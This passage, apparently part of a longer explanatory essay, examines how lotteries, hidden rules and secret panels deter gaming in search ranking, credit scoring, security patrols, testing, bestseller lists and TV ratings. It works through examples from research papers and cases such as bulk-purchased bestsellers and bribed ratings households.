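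With two publishers, every fair function also has a case where the price of anarchy is at least 1.5, even when all the qualities differ. Suppose a page is two-thirds as good as a perfect one. If the search engine ranks it above the perfect page at least a third of the time, two publishers can get stuck writing about the topics they are worse at. If it does so less often, a strong publisher may crowd out a weaker one and leave another topic uncovered, as A did. The best possible guarantee for two publishers is therefore between 1.5 and 1.683.

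### Adding a cost of manipulation

All these results concern what publishers choose to write about. The model assumes that changing a page takes no money or effort, so it cannot show how much harder a random ranking makes manipulation. It also assumes that the search engine has access to each page's true relevance, which manipulators try to disguise.

In *The Ranking Game*, Ben Basat and Kravi added a penalty for keyword stuffing in a simulation. Twenty news articles competed for each query, and their publishers could add words from the query to them. A publisher received 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, minus 0.05 for each added word. To fill each position, the search engine drew at random from the articles whose score was at least a certain fraction of the best remaining score.

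When this fraction was below 0.95, publishers stuffed fewer words than under ordinary ranking, because a higher score no longer guaranteed a higher place. When it was closer to 1, they stuffed more. A page that is slightly ahead under ordinary ranking has no reason to add words. But if the search engine orders that page and its nearest rival at random, a few extra words can put the page far enough ahead to avoid the randomization. The band of near-ties therefore has to be wide enough that a page would need many extra words to escape it.

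The random ranking didn't noticeably change the quality of the results. About 48% of the top five articles were relevant before the contest and 45% afterward, under both ordinary ranking and a random ranking with the fraction set at 0.9. The experiment used only 79 queries, too few to detect a small difference. The simulated publishers also knew the scoring formula and used a crude trick, keyword stuffing, so the result is weak evidence about modern search engines.

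The price of anarchy describes only equilibria, but competing publishers may keep adjusting their pages without ever reaching one. Softmax, a common formula for turning scores into lottery odds, gives pages with higher scores better odds without guaranteeing them first place. *The Search for Stability* (2023) proves that softmax does not produce a potential game, a type of game in which players who keep making improvements must eventually run out of them. It also proves that no similar rule does, except an even draw, which ignores the scores.

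*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) reaches the same negative result for publishers competing for credit from AI systems, although publishers in its simulations usually settled down. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024) offers a guarantee of convergence for some rules in which each further improvement to a page adds less to its weight in the lottery. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found that two standard methods for making search results more varied can, like ordinary relevance ranking, leave publishers rewriting their pages forever.

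### Tossing a coin over applicants

Strategic classification studies scoring rules whose subjects change their features to get a better result. The features might be the savings on a loan application or the test scores on a college application. Unlike the publishers' game, the theory assigns a cost to every change. It also usually assumes that the change is pure gaming, so an applicant who moves borrowed money into her savings account is no more likely to repay the loan.

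*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a high score, and the other half are unqualified and have a low one. The burden of faking a high score is half the benefit of being accepted. If the operator accepts only high scores, every unqualified applicant fakes one, so the operator accepts everybody and is right half the time, the same as if it rejected everybody.

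Suppose the operator instead accepts all high scores and a random half of the low ones. Faking a high score now raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain exactly equals the effort of faking, so nobody does it. The operator is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

Braverman and Garg prove more generally that, when rules use a single feature, one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to manipulate, under mild conditions on the effort manipulation takes. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified people spend on meeting it. The rule that prevents manipulation raises the chance of acceptance so gradually that improving the feature slightly is never worth the effort.

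Once a random rule stops applicants from faking scores, the operator has an incentive to abandon it. A low score is then a reliable sign of an unqualified applicant, so the operator could reject every low scorer and be right each time. Applicants who expected this would start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that the operator has this incentive whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. The operator therefore needs a way to prove that it held the lottery, such as the verifiable draws that cryptocurrencies use. Braverman and Garg suggest giving the operator less precise information instead, since a college that sees only rough test scores can't later decide to use exact ones.

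### How a mixture of rules changes the applicant's choice

Geary and Gouk (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to rules with any number of features. The operator publishes several rules and the odds of using each, then draws one separately for each applicant. The draw must stay hidden until the applicant has applied. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies draws in which applicants learn which rule was drawn before they apply, so they can prepare for it.

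In Geary and Gouk's model, an applicant considers every change she could make to her features and picks the one with the highest value of

expected result after the change − cost of the change.

Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from certain rejection to certain acceptance is worth 2, and moving from certain rejection to an even chance of acceptance is worth 1.

To put this in dollars, suppose a loan is worth $2,000 to each applicant, and the bank tosses a coin between a rule based on savings and a rule based on employment. Passing one rule is then worth $1,000 to someone who would otherwise fail both. Here are three applicants with different costs of faking what each rule requires:

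| Applicant | Cost to pass savings rule | Cost to pass employment rule | If the bank announces one rule | If the bank tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $600 | $1,300 | Fakes whatever it requires | Fakes savings only |
| Ben | $1,200 | $1,300 | Fakes whatever it requires | Fakes nothing |
| Cara | Already passes | $1,400 | Fakes employment if necessary | Fakes nothing |

Under the coin toss, Ann makes an expected $400 by faking her savings. Faking both would cost $1,900 and leave her only $100 ahead, so she fakes just her savings and accepts an even chance of getting the loan. Geary and Gouk call this dilution. Ben would lose $200 by faking his savings and $500 by faking both, so he fakes neither, which is deterrence. Cara already has an even chance, and raising it to certainty would cost her $1,400 for a gain of $1,000. She leaves her application as it is, which Geary and Gouk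 call settling.

The coin toss halves the value of a fake document that satisfies only one rule, although the document costs the same as before. An applicant who wants to be certain of the loan has to satisfy both rules. If Ann could pass both for $700, perhaps because the employment rule also relied mostly on her bank balance, she would do so, and the coin toss would achieve nothing. The best rules to mix are therefore accurate on their own but vulnerable to different kinds of gaming.

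### When mixing improves accuracy

All three mechanisms also affect qualified people. Suppose Ben would repay the loan, but both rules wrongly reject him. Under a single rule, he would have faked his application and been correctly approved, but the coin toss discourages him from faking, so he stays rejected. Mixing therefore helps only if the applicants it discourages are mostly unqualified.

Geary and Gouk turn this into an exact condition for an even mixture of two rules, f and g. Let a rule's strategic error be the share of decisions it gets wrong after applicants have responded to it. The benefit of mixing is

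Λ = error of f + error of g − 2 × error of the mixture.

The two rules may each be somewhat worse than the best single rule available. Call these differences the excess errors. The mixture beats the best single rule exactly when Λ is greater than the sum of the two excess errors, because

error of the mixture = error of the best single rule + ½ × (excess of f + excess of g − Λ).

In one of their experiments, on credit card fraud, Λ was about 0.33 and the excess errors totaled 0.07. Half the difference is 0.13, so the mixture made 13 fewer mistakes per 100 decisions than the best single rule. An operator who can choose any probabilities can always do at least as well as that rule, because it can use the rule 100% of the time.

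Two artificial examples show how the gain depends on the people involved. In the first, unqualified people sit in the middle of a line between two groups of qualified people. A single cutoff accepts all the unqualified people and misses many of the qualified ones on the far side, for an error of 0.61. Mixing a cutoff on the left with one on the right lowers the error to 0.5 through dilution. Accepting everybody would also be wrong half the time, so the mixed rule isn't useful. In the second example, unqualified people form a ring around a cluster of qualified people. Mixing two differently angled curves lowers the error from 0.43 to 0.34, mostly because many people in the ring are able to cross one curve but not both.

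### Tests on fraud, credit and house prices

Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of decision trees, which sort cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions. They used three datasets: 984 credit card transactions, some fraudulent; 16,714 borrowers, some in financial distress; and 20,640 house records with high or low prices. For each dataset, they built a pool of accurate trees, tried 2,000 random pairs and compared the best pair with the best single tree. They simulated gaming by calculating each applicant's best response, assuming that larger changes were disproportionately harder to make.

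The mixture raised strategic accuracy, the share of correct decisions after gaming, by up to 0.13 for fraud, 0.08 for credit and 0.15 for houses. These gains appeared only when gaming was moderately difficult. When it was very difficult, nobody did it and the single tree worked just as well. When it was very easy, everyone could satisfy both trees, and both methods did no better than guessing. At one difficulty level in the credit data, the mixture was slightly worse than the single tree.

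The reported gains are best cases because Geary and Gouk picked the cost of gaming at which the mixture had its largest advantage. But they tried only even odds and a sample of the possible pairs, so better mixtures may exist. A real bank would also have to know roughly the cost of gaming for its applicants, which the model assumes is the same for everyone.

Going from one tree to two produced a large improvement on all three datasets. Further trees helped slightly with fraud but sometimes lowered accuracy for credit and houses. In the weather-station lottery, by contrast, every extra station made successful manipulation harder to guarantee, because each thermometer has to be warmed separately. A tenth thermometer is also about as accurate as the first, whereas a tenth scoring rule is likely to be less accurate or to overlap with the others.

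In the model, each applicant gets only one draw. If Ann can reapply after every rejection, she needs to fake only her savings and keep applying until the coin toss selects savings. A bank could prevent this by reusing each applicant's first draw, as long as applicants can't reapply under another name.

### What applicants can learn from one another

Geary and Gouk compared keeping a single rule secret with publishing a mixture, using simulated applicants who shared their results. The applicants knew six trees that the operator might be using and at first considered them equally likely. They applied one after another, and each reported whether the operator had accepted them, but 5% of the reports were wrong. After each report, the applicants updated their beliefs about which tree or mixture they faced.

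At first, the secret tree did at least about as well as the published mixture on the fraud data, and considerably better on the credit and house data. But within 100 reports on the fraud data, its accuracy fell below the mixture's, to what it would have been if the operator had published the tree. The mixture kept its advantage because the reports could reveal only the odds, which applicants already knew, not the result of the next draw. Keeping the mixture secret gave an extra benefit, but only for a while.

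The credit and house results were similar, although some trees behaved so much alike that applicants never identified the one they faced. In the house data, they never became more than about 30% sure of any tree when the operator disclosed nothing. This uncertainty didn't protect the secret tree, presumably because applicants don't need to distinguish between rules they can game in the same way.

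Geary and Gouk also tested more cautious applicants, who changed their features only if the change would satisfy every tree they still considered plausible. On the credit and house data, these applicants learned nothing useful by comparing ordinary results. When 5% of them deliberately submitted applications on which the plausible trees disagreed, the secret tree lost its advantage on all three datasets, while the mixture again kept its advantage.

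The figure of 100 reports depends on there being only six candidate rules. Applicants who knew nothing about the form of the rule would probably need many more. But a secret rule protects less as people learn about it, whereas the protection from a published mixture is calculated on the assumption that they already know all they could learn.

### Is it fair to toss a coin?

A random rule can treat identical people differently. If two people with the same savings and job apply for a loan on the same day, one may get it and the other may not, purely by chance. Braverman and Garg point out that this may be illegal where the law requires identical outcomes for identical applicants. Randomness can also deny a loan to someone who deserved it and would have received it under a fixed rule.

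Geary and Gouk reply that a fixed rule isn't perfectly fair either. If the operator ignores gaming, people who can afford to fake their features get in. If it raises the threshold to keep them out, it knowingly rejects some qualified people, often those least able to game. A random mixture of rules discourages gaming, so fewer people have to spend money on it just to keep up. Applicants can also see how the operator decides, unlike with a secret rule, because it publishes both the rules and the odds.

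*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that if more people deserve something than can have it, a lottery respects everyone's claim by giving each person a chance. It also argues that a fixed cutoff treats uncertain predictions as if they were certain. Someone whose score falls just below the cutoff because of bad data will always lose, but would sometimes win a weighted lottery.

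These arguments work best for scarce goods and close cases. A college with 100 places and 300 applicants it can't tell apart has good reason to draw lots. A bank with enough money for every qualified borrower has less reason, because rejecting a qualified person at random doesn't free up a loan for anyone else. The bank would have to show that the mixture rejects fewer qualified people than a fixed rule strict enough to withstand gaming. Geary and Gouk's experiments don't settle this because they report overall accuracy, which can rise even when a rule rejects more qualified people, as long as it also rejects enough additional unqualified ones.

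## When hiding the choice beats announcing the lottery

The bank that tosses a coin between two published scoring rules hides only the result of the toss, but an operator could hide more. An exchange that settles weather contracts by lottery could keep the odds secret, so that traders don't know whether the lottery favors the airport station. It could also hide how many stations it reads.

An operator can hide three things: the result of the draw, the odds, and the resources (the number of stations, auditors or patrols). A lottery works only if the result stays hidden until it is too late for the manipulator to act on it. Hiding the odds or the resources is optional, and can help, make no difference or do harm, depending mostly on how closely the manipulator's gains match the operator's losses.

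### Hiding the odds

When the operator can audit one of two sources and the manipulator can alter only one, the best lottery makes the manipulator's expected gain the same whichever source she alters, whether or not she has seen the odds. The operator therefore does equally well publishing the odds or hiding them.

This stops being true when the manipulator can corrupt several sources at once. The payoffs below come from an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, with their abstract targets replaced by sources. The operator can audit one source, and the manipulator can corrupt two.

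| Source | Manipulator's gain, unaudited | Manipulator's gain, audited | Operator's loss, unaudited | Operator's loss, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical page | 3 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Shoe reviews | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Boot reviews | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Auditing the medical page is useful because it deters the manipulator. The audit itself comes too late to do much good, since people have already followed the advice. If the operator announces that it will audit the medical page with probability 2/3 and each of the two review sources with probability 1/6, every source is worth 5/3 to the manipulator. If the operator then slightly raises the probability of auditing the medical page, she targets the review sources, and the operator loses about 5 on average.

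If the odds are secret, the operator can't influence which sources the manipulator corrupts. Auditing the medical page saves only 1, while auditing a corrupted review source saves 3, so the operator has no reason to audit the medical page. The manipulator can work this out, so she corrupts the medical page and one of the review sources, and the operator loses 12.5. Only a public and believable commitment to auditing the medical page would affect her choice, so a private intention to audit it doesn't help.

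Korzhyk and colleagues also generated random games to see how often this matters. With a single attack, the best odds to announce were almost always still a sound choice when the attacker couldn't see them, even where their theorem didn't apply. When the attacker could strike several targets at once, those odds were no longer a sound choice in a relatively large share of games. Multiple attacks are the realistic case for most source selection, because someone who profits from manipulated web pages will rarely stop at one page.

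Hiding the odds also makes it harder for the operator to predict what a manipulator will do. A manipulator who has seen the odds needs to know only her own payoffs, but one who hasn't must also work out what the operator cares about. Korzhyk and colleagues consider it much harder to justify assuming that she can.

### A police station with a hidden patrol

Hiding resources can be more useful. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues describe a small police station with three districts to protect. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker who strikes an unpatrolled district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, while an attacker who strikes a patrolled district gains nothing. The police lose whatever the attacker gains.

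Suppose the police always reveal how many patrols they have and the odds of finding one in each district. With one patrol, they do best by splitting it evenly between A and B. An attack on either district is then worth 6 to the attacker, so the police's expected payoff is −6.

With two patrols, the police could guard A and B all the time, but the attacker would see this and take the 2 available in C. They do better by covering A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time. An attack on A is then worth 12 × 1/8 = 1.5, and an attack on C is worth 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, so the police expect to lose 1.5.

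Suppose that on two-patrol days they send one patrol out in plain clothes. The attacker sees a single patrol every day, so he can't tell which kind of day it is. On one-patrol days the police still split it between A and B, and on two-patrol days they guard both districts fully and leave C empty. The attacker expects an attack on A to be worth 6 half the time and nothing the other half, or 3 on average. That is more than the 2 from C, so he attacks A or B, and on two-patrol days he runs into the police.

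| | Police reveal the number | Police hide one patrol |
|---|---|---|
| One-patrol day | −6 | −6 |
| Two-patrol day | −1.5 | 0 |
| Average | −3.75 | −3 |

Hiding the patrol cuts the police's average loss by a fifth, even though the attacker knows that they hide one whenever they have two. He doesn't know how many patrols they have today, and that number, like the result of a lottery, is new each day. If the station had two patrols every day, he would soon find out and hiding one would be useless.

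Guo and colleagues then change one payoff. The police now gain 8 if they catch the attacker in C, perhaps because an arrest there leads them to the rest of his gang. If they hide the second patrol, nothing changes, because he never goes to C, and they still expect 0 on two-patrol days. If they reveal both patrols and the same odds as before, all three districts are worth 1.5 to him and he is willing to attack C. A quarter of the time they catch him there and gain 8, and otherwise they lose 2, which averages 0.5. Revealing is now better. By the same arithmetic, it wins whenever an arrest in C is worth more than 6. (The police again need to tilt the odds slightly so that the attacker prefers C instead of merely not minding it.)

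Guo and colleagues prove a general theorem for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In these games, a defender who may disguise some resources does at least as well as one who announces everything, however many patrols she has. An attacker who can't tell a strong defender from a weak one can't choose the best attack against either, and she gains from every mistake he makes. When their interests only partly conflict, the defender may want to steer him toward the target where an attack hurts least, which works only if he knows the odds.

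In simulations by Guo and colleagues, secrecy beat public commitment on average only when the two sides' interests were almost completely opposed. The games had 20 targets and between one and eight patrols. On a scale where 1 means exact opposition and 0 means unrelated interests, secrecy had the better average result only above about 0.93. It helped most when the number of patrols was far from what an attacker would expect, and did little for a defender of average strength. Guo and colleagues argue that real security problems are usually close to zero-sum, which would explain why police forces use plainclothes officers.

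Bets are close to zero-sum too. When someone warms a thermometer to win a weather bet, her winnings come from other traders, so an exchange that cares about those traders has good reason to hide how many stations it checks the reading against. Search can be less zero-sum. A shop that manipulates its way to second place gains a lot of money, but if its shoes are as good as its rivals', searchers lose almost nothing. The operator would rather manipulators target queries like that than medical ones, which is a reason to announce heavy checks on medical pages. Nobody has measured where a search engine would fall on Guo and colleagues' scale, so this is a judgment about the direction of the difference, not its size.

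### Revealing part of the truth

An operator can also reveal just enough to discourage an attack. Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues illustrate this with air marshals in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. With nine marshals for 20 flights, each flight has a 45% chance of carrying one. An attacker gains 1 if the flight is unguarded and loses 1 if it is guarded, so he gains 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 on average and chooses to attack. The defender loses 2 if the flight is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded, for an average loss of 0.65. With a tenth marshal, the attacker's average gain would be zero.

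The defender can make up for the missing marshal with an announcement. The captain tells passengers that a marshal is on board on all nine guarded flights and on nine of the 11 unguarded flights, chosen at random, and says nothing on the other two. The attacker knows this policy. If he hears the announcement, the chance that a marshal is on board is one-half, so his expected gain from attacking is zero and he has no reason to attack. He attacks only if he hears nothing, which happens on one flight in ten. The announcements reduce the defender's average loss from 0.65 to 0.2, while the attacker's expected gain is 0.1 with or without them.

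The attacker would have gained nothing on average from the attacks that the announcement prevents, but the defender would have lost 0.5 on each. This gap exists because the defender loses more from a successful attack than the attacker gains. In a zero-sum game the loss equals the gain, and Xu and colleagues prove that the method then achieves nothing. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*. The attacker can always ignore the message and do as well as before, and in a zero-sum game the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

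It also matters when the attacker hears the announcement. Xu and colleagues assume that he has already chosen his flight, while Rabinovich and colleagues study messages that he hears before choosing a target. Their example is a ranger who protects two rhinos and knows each morning, from radio tags, which kind of pasture they are visiting. By carefully mixing her public statements about her posts and the animals, she can convince a poacher that the rhinos are probably guarded, and the benefit over saying nothing can be arbitrarily large. But if her own schedule is the only thing she knows that the poacher doesn't, her best policy is to say nothing.

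A review site could use the air-marshal method by telling a shop, just before a suspicious batch of reviews goes live, that it has picked the batch for an audit. If the site audits half of the batches it warns about, and being caught costs the shop as much as the reviews would earn, the warning deters the shop as effectively as twice as many auditors would. The site will be tempted to warn every shop, because warnings, unlike audits, are free. Once shops notice that warned batches usually go through, they will stop taking the warnings seriously. Selective disclosure therefore requires the same proof of the site's good behavior as a public lottery.

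### When to announce what will be on the test

A test can't cover the whole syllabus, so teachers face a related choice about whether to say what it will contain. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) concluded that the better choice depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. Students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires, but it is better not to tell students who learn easily.

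Suppose a course has ten topics, the test has one question, and a correct answer is worth $100 to a student. One student needs $5 worth of effort to learn a topic. If the teacher keeps the question secret, each topic she learns earns her an expected $10, so she learns all ten. If the teacher announces the topic, she learns only that one. Another student needs $20 worth of effort per topic. If the question is secret, he also expects to earn only $10 from each topic, so he learns nothing. If the teacher announces the topic, he learns that one.

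The teacher can do better still with the second student by announcing a shortlist of four topics and keeping secret which one will be on the test. Learning each topic is then worth $25 to him, so he learns all four. With six on the list, he would again learn nothing. The teacher's best policy for this student is to reveal which part of the syllabus the test topic will come from, but not the topic itself.

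Police use shortlists of this kind when they run a crackdown, a limited period of unusually heavy enforcement. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that random crackdowns can be part of the best policy even for police who want only to minimize crime. If there are too few officers to deter anyone when spread evenly over the year, concentrating them deters people at least some of the time.

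The same reasoning applies to audits, where the goal is honesty instead of learning. If a source's owner gains little from cheating compared with the penalty, an operator with few auditors should keep secret which sources it will check, and all the owners will stay honest. If cheating is lucrative, a single audit that could hit any of ten sources deters nobody, and the operator protects more of them by announcing that it will audit one of four named sources. Announcing the four works only if owners decide separately whether to cheat. A manipulator who needs any one of the ten sources will target the six that aren't on the list, much as drivers in Rajasthan learned to avoid fixed checkpoints by taking another road.

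Lazear's result also takes the number of questions as given and assumes that the teacher knows everything the students know about themselves. The arithmetic above assumes that students care only about average rewards, not risk.

### Uncertain rewards and the fear of risk

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reverses most of these assumptions. It studies an employer who wants work on two tasks and can measure and reward both. The worker finds one task slightly easier, and only the worker knows which. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus an examiner would test, so that they would have to learn it all.

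A health service might want its hospitals to reduce both infections and waiting times. If it pays equally for the two, each hospital puts all its effort into whichever is easier for it. Paying more for reducing infections fixes the problem in hospitals where that is the harder task, but the others then work on infections alone. Letting each hospital choose between two pay formulas doesn't help, because each is tempted to pick the one meant for the other type. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of simple published formulas, in which pay rises in proportion to each measure, can make both types of hospital work on both tasks.

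Suppose the health service now tosses a coin at the end of the year and pays $100,000 per unit of effort on the measure that comes up and nothing on the other. A hospital that spent ten units on infections gets either $1 million or nothing, while one that spent five on each measure gets $500,000 for certain. The average payment is the same, so a hospital that dislikes risk will split its effort even if the second task costs it a bit more. A hospital indifferent to risk will do only the cheaper task.

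The health service publishes both formulas and the odds and hides only the result of the draw, so its scheme is an announced lottery like the bank's coin toss, although Ederer and colleagues call it opaque. The bank's coin toss put off even applicants who cared only about their average gain, because faking a document cost money and they could choose to spend nothing. But the health service's coin toss changes how the hospital divides its work only if the hospital fears risk.

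A hospital that dislikes risk will demand more pay for bearing the risk this scheme creates. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker minds risk too little, or if the employer doesn't much need the two tasks done in balance. The lottery beats every transparent scheme they consider in three situations. In the first, the worker only slightly prefers one task, so effort comes out almost even and little risk remains. In the second, the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck plays little part in the measurements. In the third, luck plays little part in the measurements or affects both in the same way, so the worker loses little insurance by having to balance them.

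Published scoring formulas encourage this sort of gaming. Ederer and colleagues cite the U.S. News law school rankings, which gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to faculty resources. Schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and created temporary jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

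A law school gets one ranking a year, and its dean may lose her job over it, so it is fair to assume that she fears risk. That assumption is poor for a company that runs thousands of web pages, since good and bad draws average out across them. Random weights on ranking signals could push a small business to make a page that is good in several ways, while having little such effect on a professional manipulator. The manipulator would still have to pay to satisfy more signals, but would treat the randomness as an ordinary business cost.

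### The hidden bookstores

For decades, The New York Times has compiled its bestseller list from weekly sales reported by a secret panel of stores, and nobody outside the paper knows exactly how. The paper says it doesn't name its sources in order to spare booksellers pressure and to "prevent people from trying to game their way onto the lists," according to an Esquire passage reposted by beSpacific. In its instructions to stores, the paper promises never to reveal their sales data and asks for information about anomalous sales.

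How much this secrecy helps depends on how much of the market the panel covers. Suppose an author needs 5,000 counted sales to reach the list. If she knows which stores report, she can buy 5,000 copies there. If she doesn't, and the reporting stores make half of all sales, she can buy 10,000 copies in stores all over the country and expect half to count, so secrecy doubles her cost. If the reporting stores made only a tenth of all sales, secrecy would multiply her cost by ten. The Times says its numbers come from tens of thousands of storefronts and online retailers, which suggests that the panel covers a large part of the market and that secrecy adds fairly little to the cost.

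In 1995 BusinessWeek reported that the two consultants who wrote *The Discipline of Market Leaders* had bought more than 10,000 copies of it in small orders at many bookstores. The book spent 15 weeks on the New York Times bestseller list. The consultants denied wrongdoing. In a contract that came to light in 2014, the marketing firm ResultSource agreed to do the same for *Real Marriage*, by the Seattle pastor Mark Driscoll and his wife, Grace. It promised to place at least 11,000 orders in one week for around $200,000. The book reached first place on the Times advice list in January 2012. A buyer who spreads orders this widely doesn't need to know which stores report sales for the list.

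It can also be easy to find out which stores are on the panel. In August 2017 a little-known novel, *Handbook for Mortals*, entered the New York Times young adult list at number one. Booksellers then told other authors online that callers had asked whether their store reported to the Times, and had ordered copies in bulk when told that it did. The Times removed the book within a day, saying its sales did not meet the criteria for inclusion. Its author said the orders were for events. Whoever made the calls, the panel's confidentiality depended on thousands of shop assistants not telling customers whether their store reported.

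The Times responded to manipulation mainly by judging the sales themselves. According to Poynter's *Cooking the Lists*, by 2004 the paper was putting a dagger next to books that had received bulk orders, while newspapers in general still refused to say which stores they used. The Times also asked for reports of odd sales and removed suspicious titles. These measures target bulk purchases directly, whether or not the buyer knows which stores are on the panel. Attempts at manipulation still sometimes succeed, according to *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026).

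In October 2026, *Roll the Calls*, by the Hollywood agent Ari Emanuel, reached second place on the Times bestseller list. Lewis (2026) reports in *Did Ari Emanuel Buy His Way Onto the 'NYT' Bestseller List?* that Publishers Weekly left the book off its own list because BookScan, a service that tracks book sales, had flagged excessive bulk sales. Bulk sales can be innocent, as when a company buys copies for its staff. Because the Times keeps its method secret, outsiders can't tell whether it missed these sales, discounted them and still ranked the book second, or decided to count them.

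### The metered homes

Television ratings depend far more on secrecy because the panels are tiny. In 2020 India's ratings body, the Broadcast Audience Research Council, had meters in about 44,000 homes to represent roughly 210 million with a television, so each metered home stood for almost 5,000 others. By the reasoning used for bookstores, a channel that didn't know where the meters were would have had to win over nearly 5,000 households to get the same effect as bribing one metered home. If a metered home's address leaked, secrecy no longer protected that home at all.

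In October 2020 the Mumbai police alleged that former employees of a research firm that looked after the meters had disclosed the addresses, and that families were receiving about 500 rupees a month, then around $7, to leave their televisions on particular channels. The channels denied it. In 2024 a court allowed prosecutors to drop the case, so no trial tested the allegations.

Within days, the ratings body stopped publishing figures for individual news channels. It resumed only in March 2022, and each figure is now a four-week average. Averaging reduces the effect of a single strange week, as it reduced the effect of the ten-second pushes in Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts. But a family paid monthly distorts all four weeks equally, so averaging does little against the scheme the police described.

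Drawing new homes would help more, because a bribed household would drop out of the panel and the briber would have to find another. An exchange can switch to a new thermometer every day at almost no cost, but a ratings firm has to find a willing family, install a meter and teach everyone in the house to use it, so it keeps the same homes for months or years. During that time, the family, the people who recruited it and the technician who installed the meter all know that the home is on the panel.

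## What secrecy costs honest participants and the designer

A family with a ratings meter doesn't need to know how the firm calculates ratings, because it only has to watch television as usual. But a loan applicant has to decide before applying how much to save or which debts to pay off, and when the bank's rule is secret, she has to guess what the bank wants. If the bank designed its rule around how informed applicants would respond, wrong guesses can make the rule fail even when nobody is trying to cheat.

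### Aiming at the wrong cutoff

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with at least $5,000 in savings. To get the loan, any applicant can and will add up to $2,000 to her account before applying, perhaps by borrowing from relatives, but no more. The bank knows this, so it sets the cutoff at $7,000. If it announces the cutoff, everyone who started with at least $5,000 tops up to $7,000 if necessary and gets the loan, and nobody else does, so the bank makes no mistakes.

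Now suppose the bank hides the cutoff, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is $6,800. Someone with $5,000 adds $1,800 and stops. Someone with $6,900 adds nothing, because she thinks she already qualifies. The bank rejects both. If 1,000 applicants have savings spread evenly between zero and $10,000, the bank turns away 200 qualified people, although the applicants' guess was less than 3% off.

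If applicants had guessed $6,990, which is closer but still too low, the bank would have rejected the same 200 people. A guess that is too high does much less damage. If applicants believe the cutoff is $7,200, only the 20 people with less than $5,200 give up, and the others save a little more than they need to. Cautious applicants would therefore aim above their best guess, but this costs them money, and those who started with barely $5,000 have nothing left to add.

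The bank could avoid most of these mistakes if it knew what applicants believed. It would then expect them to stop at $6,800 and could set the cutoff there. Its only mistake would be approving 20 people who had slightly less than $5,000. But the bank can't see applicants' guesses, and hiding the rule has made their behavior harder to predict.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure this loss as

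price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess of the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself.

The operator uses the same rule in both cases, which is designed to withstand gaming by people who know it. In the bank example, the price is 0.20 if applicants guess $6,800 and 0.02 if they guess $7,200.

The price can also be negative, because secrecy can partly make up for a badly designed rule. Suppose the bank underestimates how much people can add and sets the cutoff at $6,000. If it announces the cutoff, it approves 100 unqualified applicants, those who started with between $4,000 and $5,000. If it hides the cutoff and applicants guess $6,500, the 50 of them who started with less than $4,500 give up. The bank then makes 50 mistakes instead of 100, so the price is −0.05.

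Ghalme and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees a positive price. Consider everyone whose result depends on whether the rule is public. All of them get accepted if they know the rule and rejected if they have to guess, never the other way around, because an applicant who knows the rule gets in whenever she can afford to. Rejecting a qualified person adds a mistake, and rejecting an unqualified one removes a mistake. But hiding the rule can't remove more mistakes than the public rule makes. The price is therefore certain to be positive if

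share of people affected > 2 × error of the public rule.

The better the public rule, the easier it is to meet this condition, so a designer whose rule withstands gaming has the most to lose by hiding it. The affected group can also be large even when people's guesses are nearly right. Applicants do no more than they have to, so they cluster where they believe the cutoff is, and a small error puts them all on the wrong side.

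### Borrowers who learn from their friends

In one simulation, Ghalme and colleagues gave each applicant a single score and let her see the results of between 4 and 4,096 others. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with a few examples. It fell to about 0.3 with 100 examples and then stopped falling, even though applicants by then knew the rule almost perfectly.

A second simulation used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending site where individuals fund one another's loans. The simulated borrowers could change six features, such as the amount they asked for and how much of their card limit they used. When the rule was public, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule that nobody tried to game, which was right 84% of the time. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had seen few examples, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. With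 few examples, the hidden rule wrongly rejected roughly half of the qualified borrowers. Borrowers who had seen 128 examples often changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024 examples, most changed them in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough.

Prosper's data also included a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could work out what particular borrowers would have learned from their contacts. One borrower would have gotten a loan if she had left her application alone, but all except one of her contacts had been turned down, so she changed it and was rejected. Another had few contacts and wrongly concluded that qualifying would be too hard. Secrecy thus hurts people who know few other applicants, or unrepresentative ones. A professional manipulator who can submit hundreds of test applications can learn much more about the rule than an honest person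 who applies once.

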